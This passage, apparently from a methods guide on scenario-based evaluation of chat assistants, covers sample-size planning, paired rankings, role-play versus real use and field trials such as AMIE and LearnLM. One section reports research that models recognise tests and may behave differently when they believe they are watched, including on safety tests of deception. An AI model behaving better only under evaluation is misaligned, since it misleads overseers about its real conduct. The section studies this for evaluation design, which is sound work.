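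Players don't all have to play the same scenarios. Judd and colleagues give an example of 30 participants who can each manage 15 responses. The study covers only 15 items if everyone sees the same ones, and 450 if everyone sees different ones, which may be too many to prepare. A compromise is to form three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45. Evaluators could divide players and scenarios in the same way.

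### When more scenarios are a poor use of money

The table of equal totals makes 340 scenarios with one pair each look best, but it assumes that scenarios cost nothing to write. If a scenario costs $c_S$ to write and test and a matched pair costs $c_P$ to collect and judge, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{E}{I} \cdot \frac{c_S}{c_P}}.$$

With the illustrative variances, seven pairs per scenario is best if a scenario costs about eight times as much as a pair. If a scenario costs £400 and a pair costs £40, an evaluator with £40,000 could afford 90 scenarios with one pair each, for a standard error of 0.16, or 55 scenarios with eight pairs each, for a standard error of 0.10, so writing as many scenarios as possible would be a mistake in this case.

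If scenarios take little effort to write, as when a language model drafts them, the best number of pairs per scenario is lower. But the new scenarios have to differ in ways that matter. Changing the customer's name and the size of the bill would add little, because a system that handles one version well will probably do the same with the others.

If a company's assistant does exactly ten things and the bank has a scenario for each, there are no other uses to generalise to, so the first term disappears. Ten scenarios with 34 pairs each then have a standard error of 0.08. Adding scenarios would help only if the cases within a use differed. "Refund a bill", for example, can cover many different disputes, so very few banks are complete.

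More commonly, the bank is neither complete nor a random sample. The LearnLM team deliberately chose scenarios to cover different subjects and learners. This spread may make the average more precise than random sampling would, but the interval doesn't account for uses the writers would never have thought of. It is best read as an estimate of how much the result might change if similar people wrote another bank by the same method.

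Repeating a scenario also helps when the result for that scenario matters in itself. To find out whether an assistant gives safe advice to a tenant facing eviction tonight, an evaluator needs many conversations about that situation, even though they do little to improve the estimate of the overall average.

### How many players and judges

If the same people take part repeatedly, their preferences add to the uncertainty. Suppose judges differ in how much they lean towards A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each reads a similar number of pairs. Their leanings then add $0.25/J$ to the variance, where $J$ is the number of judges. This alone would give a standard error of about 0.03 with the 228 judges in the main LearnLM study and 0.17 with the nine in the medical study, however many transcripts they read. The same calculation applies to players.

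The number of judges per pair is separate from the number of judges in the study. Suppose half of $E$ comes from the conversation and half from the judge's reaction to it. With 49 scenarios and seven pairs on each, going from one judge per pair to three would lower the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.10. Doubling the scenarios instead would lower it to 0.08 but cost more. Several judges per pair are still useful for measuring agreement and finding transcripts that need a closer look.

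An evaluator with a fixed amount of judging time should generally have many judges read a few pairs each. The need to train each judge limits how many can be used, and if a judge reads only one pair, the evaluator can't tell whether an unusual rating reflects the judge or the conversation. Five or ten pairs per judge, drawn from different scenarios, is a sensible compromise.

### Evidence from medical examinations

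Medical schools have measured how much performance varies from case to case. In their practical examinations, students go through a series of stations, most with a standardised patient, and an examiner marks each encounter. A student who does well at one station may do badly at the next, which medical educators call *case specificity*.

Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, analysed the scores of 278 students in Mexico City who were each tested at 18 stations. Consistent differences between students accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in scores. Variation in each student's performance from station to station, together with random error, accounted for 51%. These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between students' scores at any two stations.

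Generalisability studies like this one estimate each source of variation, then calculate how dependable a longer or shorter examination would be. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, did this when five Korean medical schools cut their examination from 12 cases to eight. Examiners marked about 20 checklist items per case. The dependability of a student's total is

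$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pc}^2/c + \sigma_r^2/(cm)},$$

where $c$ is the number of cases and $m$ is the number of items in each. The numerator is the variance between students. The other terms are the variance in how well each case suits each student, and the remaining variance between checklist marks. $G$ is roughly the correlation to expect between students' scores in two such examinations with different cases.

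On the first day, the three variances were 1.45%, 2.60% and 42.58% of the total, which gives a $G$ of 0.71. On all four days, scores varied more with how well a case suited a student than with overall differences between students.

Park and colleagues cite recommended values of at least 0.90 for certification, 0.80–0.89 for examinations such as finals, and 0.70–0.79 when less is at stake. With the first day's variances and 20 items per case, reaching 0.80 would take about 13 cases and reaching 0.90 about 30. At 12 minutes each, 30 cases would take six hours.

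They suggest adding checklist items rather than cases, partly because two more cases would require 32 more examiners and eight more patients. But in their projections for the first day, going from eight cases to nine, with 18 items each, would raise $G$ from 0.70 to 0.73 by adding only 18 items. Reaching 0.73 with eight cases would take 24 items each, or 48 extra items in total. Even with unlimited items, eight cases could reach only about 0.82. Similarly, adding questions to a judge's form can't make up for having too few scenarios.

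The numbers don't transfer directly to AI systems. A medical school examination has to separate hundreds of students with similar training, while an evaluator may be comparing two systems that differ widely. In *EVA-Bench*, the interaction between system and scenario was usually fairly small. Medical students also normally see each case once, but evaluators can give an AI system the same case repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts, which lets them measure how much of the variation is luck.

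### Ranking more than two systems

With several systems, evaluators often turn the results of paired comparisons into one rating per system. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each system has a single strength, and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths. On the Elo scale, which many people know from chess,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

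Two systems with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a system with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. The software finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every rating would not change any system's predicted chance of winning.

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* uses this model to rank five systems based on which tutor the judges thought was better. The table shows the reported win rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the gap each implies.

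| Rival | Gemini's wins, ties excluded | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 78 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 158 points |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | 184 points |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 261 points |

The number of match-ups suggested that the arena never paired Gemini's rivals with one another. The players' comments also suggest this, since Gemini is one of the tutors in every comparison where the appendix identifies both.

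The ratings therefore add nothing to Gemini's four win rates. Under the model, ChatGPT-4o would beat Claude about 61% of the time, but no judge compared them. The prediction could be wrong if quality has more than one dimension. For example, ChatGPT-4o might do fairly well against a strict tutor because some judges prefer its friendliness, but lose that advantage against another friendly tutor. Judges would have to compare the two systems directly to find out.

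Matching every system with every other would have been a better use of the same 1,333 match-ups. If the five systems were close in quality and the Bradley-Terry model held, the estimate of Gemini's lead over each rival would be just as precise, because comparisons between rivals contribute indirectly. The variance due to noise in the estimated gaps between rivals would fall by half. Pairing one system with each of the other four makes more sense if the evaluator only wants to know whether a new system beats each existing one, and doesn't want to depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

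Analysts need to decide how to count ties before the analysis starts. If A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 20, and 50 are ties, leaving out the ties gives A 60% and a lead of 70 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each system gives A 55% and a lead of 35 points. The model can also be extended to estimate the chance of a tie. Leaving ties out is reasonable if readers can see how many there were, but otherwise two systems that judges can rarely distinguish may seem far apart.

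Counting wins also discards the strength of each preference. When physicians in LearnLM's medical study judged which system tutored better, their average preference for LearnLM was only 6.1% of the maximum, yet they chose it in a clear majority of assessments. Both results are accurate, but the win count sounds much more decisive.

Clustering affects rankings too. The arena's ratings have bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the ratings. If the software resamples individual assessments, it treats them as independent, and the intervals will usually be too narrow. Resampling whole scenarios, with all their match-ups and assessments, accounts for differences between scenarios. An evaluator who does this 1,000 times can also report how often each system ranked first.

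### What to publish

Other people need enough detail to run the evaluation again and to check the analysis.

| What to publish | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| The scenario template, example scenarios and weights | To write a comparable bank |
| Exact system versions, dates, settings and instructions | To know what the evaluators tested |
| How the evaluators recruited, trained and screened players and judges | To find similar people |
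| Every question and its possible answers, in order | To collect comparable ratings |
| The number of pairs for each pairing and scenario | To spot gaps and uneven coverage |
| All exclusions, missing ratings and ties | To see whether these choices affected the result |
| The statistical model, code and estimated variances | To check the intervals and plan the next study |
| Results for each scenario | To see whether a few scenarios account for the lead |

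*LearnLM* prints its template, questionnaires and several complete scenarios, lists the system versions, and describes its regression in detail. It gives intervals for the averages but not the estimated variation between scenarios and between people, so someone planning a second study can't tell whether to spend more on scenarios or on judges.

The most useful thing to release is a file with one row per rating. Each row should give the rating, the two systems and their order, and anonymous codes for the scenario, player, judge and pair of conversations. Other researchers can then fit a different model or count ties differently, even if the scenarios stay private.

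Evaluators should also say what would count as repeating the result. Suppose the first run, with 49 scenarios and seven pairs on each, finds a lead of 0.5 points, and a second run finds 0.2. If the second run used the same scenarios, the expected standard error of the change is 0.11, so a drop of 0.3 would suggest a change in something else, such as the players or the systems. If it used 49 new scenarios, the expected standard error is 0.16, and chance would be a more plausible explanation.

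## How far role-play departs from real use

Someone playing a tenant can know every fact of the dispute without needing the money at stake. Bad advice doesn't harm the player, and a slow system only makes a paid session longer. A real tenant might give up after two useless replies, or close the chat and call the landlord. If players read long replies patiently, answer every question and stay to the end, scenarios may measure how well systems serve players rather than real users, and a system that wastes people's time would score only slightly worse.

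The objection that role-play departs from real use combines three questions. They are whether real users get into the situation the scenario describes, whether players write, wait and give up as they would outside the study, and whether the system that wins with players would also win with real users. The answers can differ. For example, a scenario taken from a real complaint may still produce unnaturally calm customers, who may still prefer the better system.

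### Recruited callers and real passengers

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) was an early test of how role-play differs from real use. It compared 200 calls from the public with 102 from recruited participants, all to the same version of Let's Go, an automated system that gave Pittsburgh bus times. The public reached Let's Go by calling the transport authority's telephone line after its operators had gone home.

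The 39 recruits came from the University of Pittsburgh and called from a landline in a laboratory. They had three trips to ask about, shown as maps and pictures, and were paid the same whether or not they succeeded. This was normal practice; only one of the 15 earlier studies that Ai and colleagues reviewed had used a market research firm to find likely users.

Most real callers opened with a bus route number, because many already knew their route and only wanted the timetable. Recruits often opened with a place because their tasks required it. This difference came from poorly chosen tasks and had little to do with acting. A scenario about someone who takes the same bus every day would have corrected it.

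Recruits also used more words per turn, took more turns and spoke faster than real callers. Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more often and used the telephone keypad more. Ai and colleagues point out that these habits call for different designs. A long help message may suit a recruit who listens to all of it, but a real caller who interrupts will miss the end.

The system completed 80.7% of the recruits' calls and 67% of the public's. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and reported a result, whether or not the result was right. Motivation may explain less of this gap than it seems to, because 20% of the public's first turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% of recruits'. If every call that began this way had failed, the completion rate for the rest would be about 84% for the public and 82% for recruits.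 Some of those callers probably spoke up a moment later, so noise could explain a good part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

With only one system, the study couldn't test whether a ranking would carry over.

### A ranking that changed

Three years later, a competition on the same bus line tested this. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a controlled test of four systems, followed by live service for the three most stable ones. The callers in the controlled test were mainly spoken-dialogue researchers. Each had eight scenarios, presented mostly as pictures, and called every system twice. In July and August 2010, the three systems in live service took turns answering calls from the public, two days at a time.

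The table gives the share of calls in which the system gave a correct answer, according to people who checked the logs.

| System | Controlled test | Live calls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | −4.6 points |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | −24.8 points |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | −2.7 points |

SYS3 led SYS4 by 14.8 points with the researchers but trailed it by 7.3 points with the public. This 22.1-point swing has a standard error of about 6.6 points, based on the published standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the controlled test had only eight scenarios.

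The other two pairs kept their order. SYS4 beat SYS1 by 9.7 points in the controlled test and 11.6 points live. SYS3 also stayed ahead of SYS1, but its lead shrank from 24.5 points to 4.3, which could easily be chance.

With all three systems, the public's calls were shorter than the role-players', with fewer turns and fewer words per turn, but only SYS3 performed much worse with the public.

Speech recognition seems to explain the difference. In the controlled test, SYS3 and SYS4 misrecognised about the same share of words, 27.9% and 27.5%. With the public, the figures rose to 42.5% and 35.7%. SYS4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, and Black and colleagues suggest that this guided ordinary callers towards answers it could recognise. The callers in the controlled test were researchers who built such systems, so they may not have needed the guidance.

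This is the best evidence that a scenario-based ranking can fail, but it doesn't show that role-play caused the failure, because the callers, their surroundings and their requests all changed at once. Most of the researchers didn't know Pittsburgh, and they usually called from quieter places. Bus passengers playing the same scenarios on their mobile phones might have put SYS4 first.

The same thing could happen with text assistants, even though they don't process speech. For example, one broadband assistant might ask for the cancellation date, then the reference, then the amount, while another invites customers to explain the whole problem. Experienced role-players may do better with the second and find the first tedious, but customers typing on a train may need the first.

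### Assigned tasks and people's own

Researchers who study search engines have come closer to isolating the effect of an assigned task. In *Experimental components for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval systems*, Borlund (2000) had people search both for information they wanted themselves and for information that a short cover story gave them a reason to look up. In one story, a student about to graduate wants to know what qualifications employers will expect. Borlund found no significant difference in how people searched in the two cases.

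In a later experiment, *Interactive Retrieval Using Simulated versus Real Work Task Situations* (2013), 42 people each did one assigned task and one they brought themselves. The two kinds of task differed in some characteristics, but the kind of task had no significant effect on how people searched or how well they did.

These results are encouraging, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. With 42 people doing both tasks, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and would often miss a smaller one. Both tasks also took place within a study, so comparing them can't show how taking part in a study affects people's behaviour.

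In *The IIR evaluation model*, Borlund (2003) turned the findings into advice on writing tasks. She reports that people treated a cover story most like a need of their own when they could relate to it, found it interesting, and had enough context to act on. An interesting topic could partly make up for a situation that people found hard to relate to. She recommends piloting the tasks, varying their order, fitting them to the people who will do them, and having those people bring a real need of their own as a baseline. The pilot group's own needs can also suggest tasks.

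Evaluators adopted the cover stories far more readily than the advice on how to use them. In *A study of the use of simulated work task situations*, Borlund (2016) examined 67 studies and judged that three had fitted their tasks to the participants. Two had included people's own needs, and neither had used them as a baseline. One study told museum visitors that they had bought an old powder horn at a flea market and that a friend disputed its history. Another told students that they had just moved to Boston, wanted to buy a home and had heard about lead paint. Participants will search for such things even when the story doesn't fit them, because people in experiments tend to do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call the good-subject effect. A participant's cooperation is therefore not evidence that the scenario is realistic.

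The LearnLM scenarios suit their role-players poorly by Borlund's standard, because experienced tutors have to imagine being students who can't debug a short program. But her standard is very strict, since she objects to asking people to plan a trip they aren't going to take. Few evaluators could find enough real tenants whose landlord is changing the locks that evening, and it would be wrong to make those tenants try two chatbots before getting help.

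For less urgent problems, Borlund's remedy is to leave the details open. The broadband company could have real customers think of the last charge they questioned and ask both assistants whether it was correct, although the company might not know the right answer for every customer.

Even a well-written task may be too tidy. Borlund, in *Framing of different types of information needs within simulated work task situations*, found it difficult to build curiosity into tasks for teenagers and their teachers. According to *Queries in authentic work tasks* (Saastamoinen and Järvelin, 2016), people at work seldom think of a search as a separate task. Someone drafting a contract might ask an assistant about one clause, take a phone call, and come back with a question about another. In a scenario, one of these questions usually becomes the whole conversation.

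### Doctors who know that the patient is an actor

The party being tested may also behave differently from usual. Researchers can study this with standardised patients by comparing doctors who know they are seeing an actor with doctors who don't.

For *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues sent actors to family doctors in the Dutch province of Limburg. The actors complained of headache, diarrhoea or shoulder pain, or came for a diabetes check. The doctors had agreed to such visits but didn't know when they would happen, and they detected none of the 156 visits. Months later, 34 of the doctors saw the same four cases at the medical school, played by different actors. This time the researchers filmed the doctors and told them to do their best, free of time pressure.

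The doctors did much more when they knew it was a test, averaging 81.8 actions across the four cases, such as questions, physical checks and advice, compared with 54.7 in their own surgeries. They carried out 72% of the actions that national standards required, rather than 55%. They also did more than twice as many unnecessary things and took 56 minutes rather than 39.

The order of the doctors also changed. Their total scores in the two settings had a correlation of −0.04, so doing more in the examination didn't predict doing more in practice. Rethans and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.45 when they scored doctors by the share of their actions that were necessary, divided by the time taken. They conclude that examinations can predict practice if the scoring accounts for efficiency and time. But consultation time alone had a correlation of 0.49 and efficiency alone only 0.08, so the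 0.45 may mostly reflect that slow doctors were slow in both settings.

Four cases are too few to rank doctors reliably, so the correlation would probably have been modest even if the doctors had behaved identically. The doctors also had no other patients waiting during the examination. Knowing about the actors may therefore account for only part of the change.

*Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) combines two studies that used the same actors and cases, and finds a similar gap. In one study, the actors visited 111 qualified specialists in internal medicine unannounced. In the other, 59 final-year medical students knew they were seeing actors. The specialists did worse, with 0.43 times the students' odds of planning appropriate care and 0.45 times their odds of following up a medical warning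 sign.

Schwartz and colleagues assume that the specialists were at least as competent as the students, and so attribute the gap to the unannounced visits. That is plausible, but the gap can't be attributed to awareness of being tested alone, because students may also be more used to performing for actors, and the specialists had a normal day's work to do.

Doctors rarely detect actors posing as patients. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* cites three reports in which doctors detected about 3% of them. AI systems may detect role-play more often.

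### Systems that recognise a test

When asked, language models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts (413 from tests and 333 from real use) to 12 models. The models answered up to five questions about where each transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors, so future models will probably be even better at recognizing tests.

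These figures probably overstate how easily a model would recognise a scenario. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, which look more like an exam than a scenario such as a customer's complaint would. The mix of material also made the tests slightly easier to identify. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest were mostly coding sessions and similar work. Using only the format, a rule that called every chat a test and everything else real would score 0.60.

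The questions that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked suggest what can reveal that a conversation is a test. For example, they asked whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, with spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and follow-ups that react to what came before. A player who copies the scenario's wording would probably not seem natural. Simulated users may stand out even more because they tend to be so polite and articulate.

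The assistant's replies also affect how real a conversation looks. In one experiment, six models judged real sessions produced by each of the six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. Although every session was real, the model that produced it accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. The same scenario may therefore seem more staged to one system than to another, even if the player behaves identically with both.

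As with the errors of user simulators, recognising a test distorts a comparison only if it changes one system's behaviour more than the other's. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't measure this, but it cites several experiments in which altering models' internal signals for being tested changed their behaviour on safety tests. Recognising a test therefore does affect some behaviours in some models. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

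There is much less evidence about ordinary conversations. A tutoring system that detects a test might follow the teacher's instructions more carefully than it would with a real student. If the system it is compared with doesn't detect the test, the first gains an advantage that would disappear in real use. But both systems are designed to give good answers whether or not they are being tested, and a system has less room to change its behavior when explaining a television charge than when being tested on whether it will deceive its developers.

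Evaluators can't rely on systems to mention when they recognize a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of safety tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning before answering mentioned it less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't mean they recognized tests less often.

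### Is free conversation any more real?

Defenders of scenarios can reply that free conversation with paid participants is artificial too. These people are also there for the money, and many have to stay for a set time or send a minimum number of messages.

The reply is good as far as the situation goes. The participants who made small talk with Meena had no particular reason to talk to it. A scenario about a disputed deposit is much closer to the reasons people use a chatbot, even if the dispute is invented.

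People behave more like real users in free conversation than in role-play, at least when they choose a topic that matters to them. They know their own circumstances, use their own words, and can tell whether the answer helped. Someone playing a tenant, for example, can only guess whether the tenant would feel reassured.

The evidence on rankings mildly favours the defenders. When Ji and colleagues prescribed a topic, the ten chatbots scored almost exactly as they had in free conversation. Borlund's searchers treated assigned needs and their own alike. Both results suggest that assigning a task adds little artificiality once people are taking part in a study. Differences were larger on the Pittsburgh bus line, where researchers compared study participants with people who actually needed to catch a bus.

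So the reply is a good argument against replacing scenarios with paid free conversation for realism, but not against studying real use instead, because scenarios and paid conversation are both artificial and can agree with each other while both being wrong.

Evaluators can give players some of the stake that real customers have. They can set no minimum length and let players leave whenever the customer would, on full pay, so that staying with a tiresome assistant takes up their own time. This will attract some people who quit immediately with both systems. Evaluators can screen them out, provided they do so without looking at which system each person left.

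### Checking players against real logs

The most useful logs come from one of the systems in the comparison. Users react to what a system writes, so a difference between players using assistant B and customers using assistant A could come from the assistants rather than from the role-play. If the broadband company already has A on its website, it should compare players' conversations with A to customers' conversations with A about similar charges.

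*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes a way to compare the two sets. Its developers summarise the main task in each real conversation, have a simulated user attempt the same task, and compare the two collections on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, identity, knowledge and error. The method would work equally well with human players. It compares whole distributions because averages can hide a mismatch. If half of the customers write three words and half write 39, they average 21 words, the same as players who always write 21.

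For the billing dispute, five measures would cover most of what could go wrong.

| Measure | What a gap may mean | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | Players explain more, or less, than customers do | Cut the scenario to bare facts |
| Spelling mistakes and missing words | The assistants are getting unusually clean text | Have players use their own phones |
| Facts in the first message | The opening gives away too much or too little | Base openings on logged ones |
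| Requests to repeat or explain | Players understand the replies too easily | Recruit customers instead of experts |
| Departures before the problem is solved | Players are too patient | Drop the minimum length |

Drop-out deserves particular attention because it can reverse a ranking. Let $p_k$ be the share of scenario conversations that a system resolves with its $k$th reply, and let $h$ be the share of real users who leave after each reply that hasn't solved their problem. A rough estimate of the system's success with real users is

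$$\hat{p} = \sum_k p_k (1-h)^{k-1}.$$

Suppose that with role-players who never give up, system A resolves 80% of disputes, always with its sixth reply, and system B resolves 70%, always with its third. If 10% of the remaining customers in real use leave after each unsuccessful reply, A's estimated success rate falls to 47% and B's to 57%.

The calculation assumes that customers leave both assistants at the same rate. Assistant A might keep them longer if its questions show that it is making progress. The logs can also mislead, because a customer who leaves without comment may have found the answer. The company could count a departure as a failure only if the customer contacts it again about the same charge within, say, two weeks, but that would still miss customers who gave up for good.

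Evaluators can also mix staged and real transcripts and ask people to tell them apart. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports such a test of simulated users, in which annotators labelled 64 transcripts as coming from a real user or an AI. They were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing, but with so few transcripts their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 64%. The researchers had matched the number of turns and standardised the formatting. This keeps annotators from relying on superficial clues, but it also hides differences in length, one of the ways players differ from real users, so passing this test can't replace the comparison with logs.

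Some real conversations look less realistic than others, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) accounts for this. Its tests pick up real sessions with AI agents partway through and continue them artificially. A judge compares each continuation with a genuine session and picks the more realistic one, then does the same for the original session that was continued. If the original wins 45% of its comparisons and the continuation wins 43%, the artificial continuation has reduced realism very little, even though both figures are below half.

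As a further check, the company could use Borlund's baseline and have some customers take both the scenario and a billing question of their own to both assistants, in random order. If A leads by ten points on the scenarios and by nine on the customers' own questions, the invented dispute probably isn't causing A's lead. If the lead disappears on their own questions, the scenario result may not hold in real use, unless those questions were easier.

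### Checking the system

The simplest check is to search the system's replies, and any reasoning it writes, for remarks about being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* uses such a scan, with a separate label for models that seem unsure whether they are being tested. Such remarks are informative, but their absence is only weak evidence that the system didn't suspect a test.

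A second check varies what the assistant is told about the user. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists pairs of opening lines, such as "You are interacting with a real user" and "You are interacting with an AI evaluator". The broadband company could run each scenario with both lines and compare how often the assistant follows its refund policy. A clear difference would show that the assistant's conduct depends on whom it believes it is talking to. If there is no difference, the assistant may be consistent, or it may not have believed the line. The main comparison should use neither line, because conversations with real customers don't include one.

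The company can also compare how A behaves in the scenarios and in the logs. Suppose A promises a refund before asking for the reference in 3% of staged disputes and 12% of real ones. Either the players' messages were easier to handle than customers' messages, or A behaves better when tested. To find out which, the company can take real conversations in which A made the mistake, remove everything from the mistake onwards, and have A reply again several times. It should do the same with conversations in which A asked for the reference first, since choosing only failures would exaggerate any improvement. If A makes the mistake about as often as it did with customers, the players' messages are the likelier cause of the gap.

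All these comparisons with logs concern A, the assistant that customers already use. B has no logs, and it may respond to impatient or staged customers quite differently from A. SYS3 did well with role-players, but its result fell by 25 points when the public used it, while a rival's barely changed. The company can't find out whether B's result would fall in the same way until real customers have used it.

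## Combining scenarios with free conversation and field trials

Scenarios, free conversation, logs and field trials are suited to different questions, so most decisions about a conversational system need more than one of them. In a *field trial*, real users try the system where they would normally use it, and evaluators measure what happens to them. Scenarios usually come first, because a player who gets dangerous advice has no need to act on it.

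| Method | Best for | What it misses | Privacy and consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Comparing close rivals and reaching rare or dangerous cases | How often those cases arise, and what happens to real users | Few problems with invented facts, but players need a warning about distressing parts |
| Free conversation | Finding uses nobody listed | Most rare uses | People may mention private matters, so they need to know who will read the transcript |
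| Logs | Measuring how often uses and failures occur | What a different system would have done | Users wrote for their own purposes, and those who refuse to share are missing |
| Field trials | Measuring effects on people, such as learning | Anything outside the conditions of the trial | Participants have to agree, and those who agree may be unusual |

### AMIE, from actors to patients

AMIE is a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 20 primary care physicians in a double-blind study. Actors playing patients consulted AMIE and a physician by text chat on the same scenario, in random order. Specialist physicians and the actors then rated both. The journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, covers 159 scenarios from Canada,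 the UK and India. In it, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and AMIE did better on 30 of the 32 measures rated by specialists and 25 of the 26 rated by actors.

Tu and colleagues warned that the physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat. A later pilot, in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), suggests that this mattered. It was also a role-play study, in which actors rather than patients consulted AMIE and physicians by text, voice or video, and an automated judge scored how well each took the patient's history. AMIE scored 78.3% by both text and voice, while the physicians scored 57.5% by text and 77.5% by voice, so AMIE's lead was about 21 points by text but only about one by voice. The margins of error are wide and AMIE had changed since the first study, but some of its advantage in that study may have come from the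 use of text chat.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE at a clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency problems chatted with it up to five days before their appointments. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript, and reviewers established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October.

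The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. They did make remarks to three patients, once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who also saw a clinician, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

In the clinic, blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, and they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. This doesn't overturn AMIE's earlier lead, because the two stages compared different systems under different conditions. In the clinic, the clinicians could examine patients, read their records and consult AMIE's transcript, and AMIE was a newer version built on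 Gemini 2.5.

The clearest difference was in trust, which Brodeur and colleagues report was consistently lower than in the simulated studies. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Role-play was always likely to mislead on this question, because an actor has no medical secrets to protect.

The clinic also produced situations that are easy to leave out of a scenario. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their visit, and had to leave the study because it excluded their problems, one concerning pregnancy and the other mental health. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, so even an excellent conversation might not have affected care.

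Brodeur and colleagues used the actor studies to help decide who could take part, excluding mental health complaints because no simulated study had tested AMIE on them. Google then went back to actors to test video, so actor studies can follow field trials as well as precede them.

### What the classroom trial says about LearnLM

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* did not test whether a tutor helps real students learn, leaving that to randomised trials. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) report one such trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, who used Eedi, an online maths platform, in May and June 2025.

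When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned each student to written hints or tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every message before the student saw it.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
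| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one follow-up question right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of lasting learning. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the 95% interval (−1.4 to +12.4) includes zero.

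The supervising tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most two characters changed. If a session had eight drafts and edits were independent, tutors would still have made a larger change in about 88% of sessions. The trial therefore measured LearnLM and an expert working together, and can't show how well students would have learned from LearnLM alone.

The trial can't confirm the earlier rankings either, because it compared LearnLM with people and hints, not with another AI tutor. But it does support the judges on one point, since all five tutors the researchers interviewed brought up how LearnLM guides students with questions, which is close to what the judges had valued.

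But the tutors also found fault with that habit. They made 44.3% of their edits to change the pace and avoid exasperating students, often because LearnLM kept probing after a student had reached the answer. Role-play could easily understate this problem, since the players had to keep talking. Some real students might have stopped answering if the tutors hadn't been supervising.

Researchers could test the earlier ratings directly by randomly assigning students to LearnLM or to a system that judges had ranked lower, with the same supervision for both. Judging from the width of the interval, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference would need about three times as much data as this one. Two good AI tutors may well differ by less, which would take even more data to detect, so evaluators can't run such a trial for every new version.

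### Three kinds of testing in NIST's pilot

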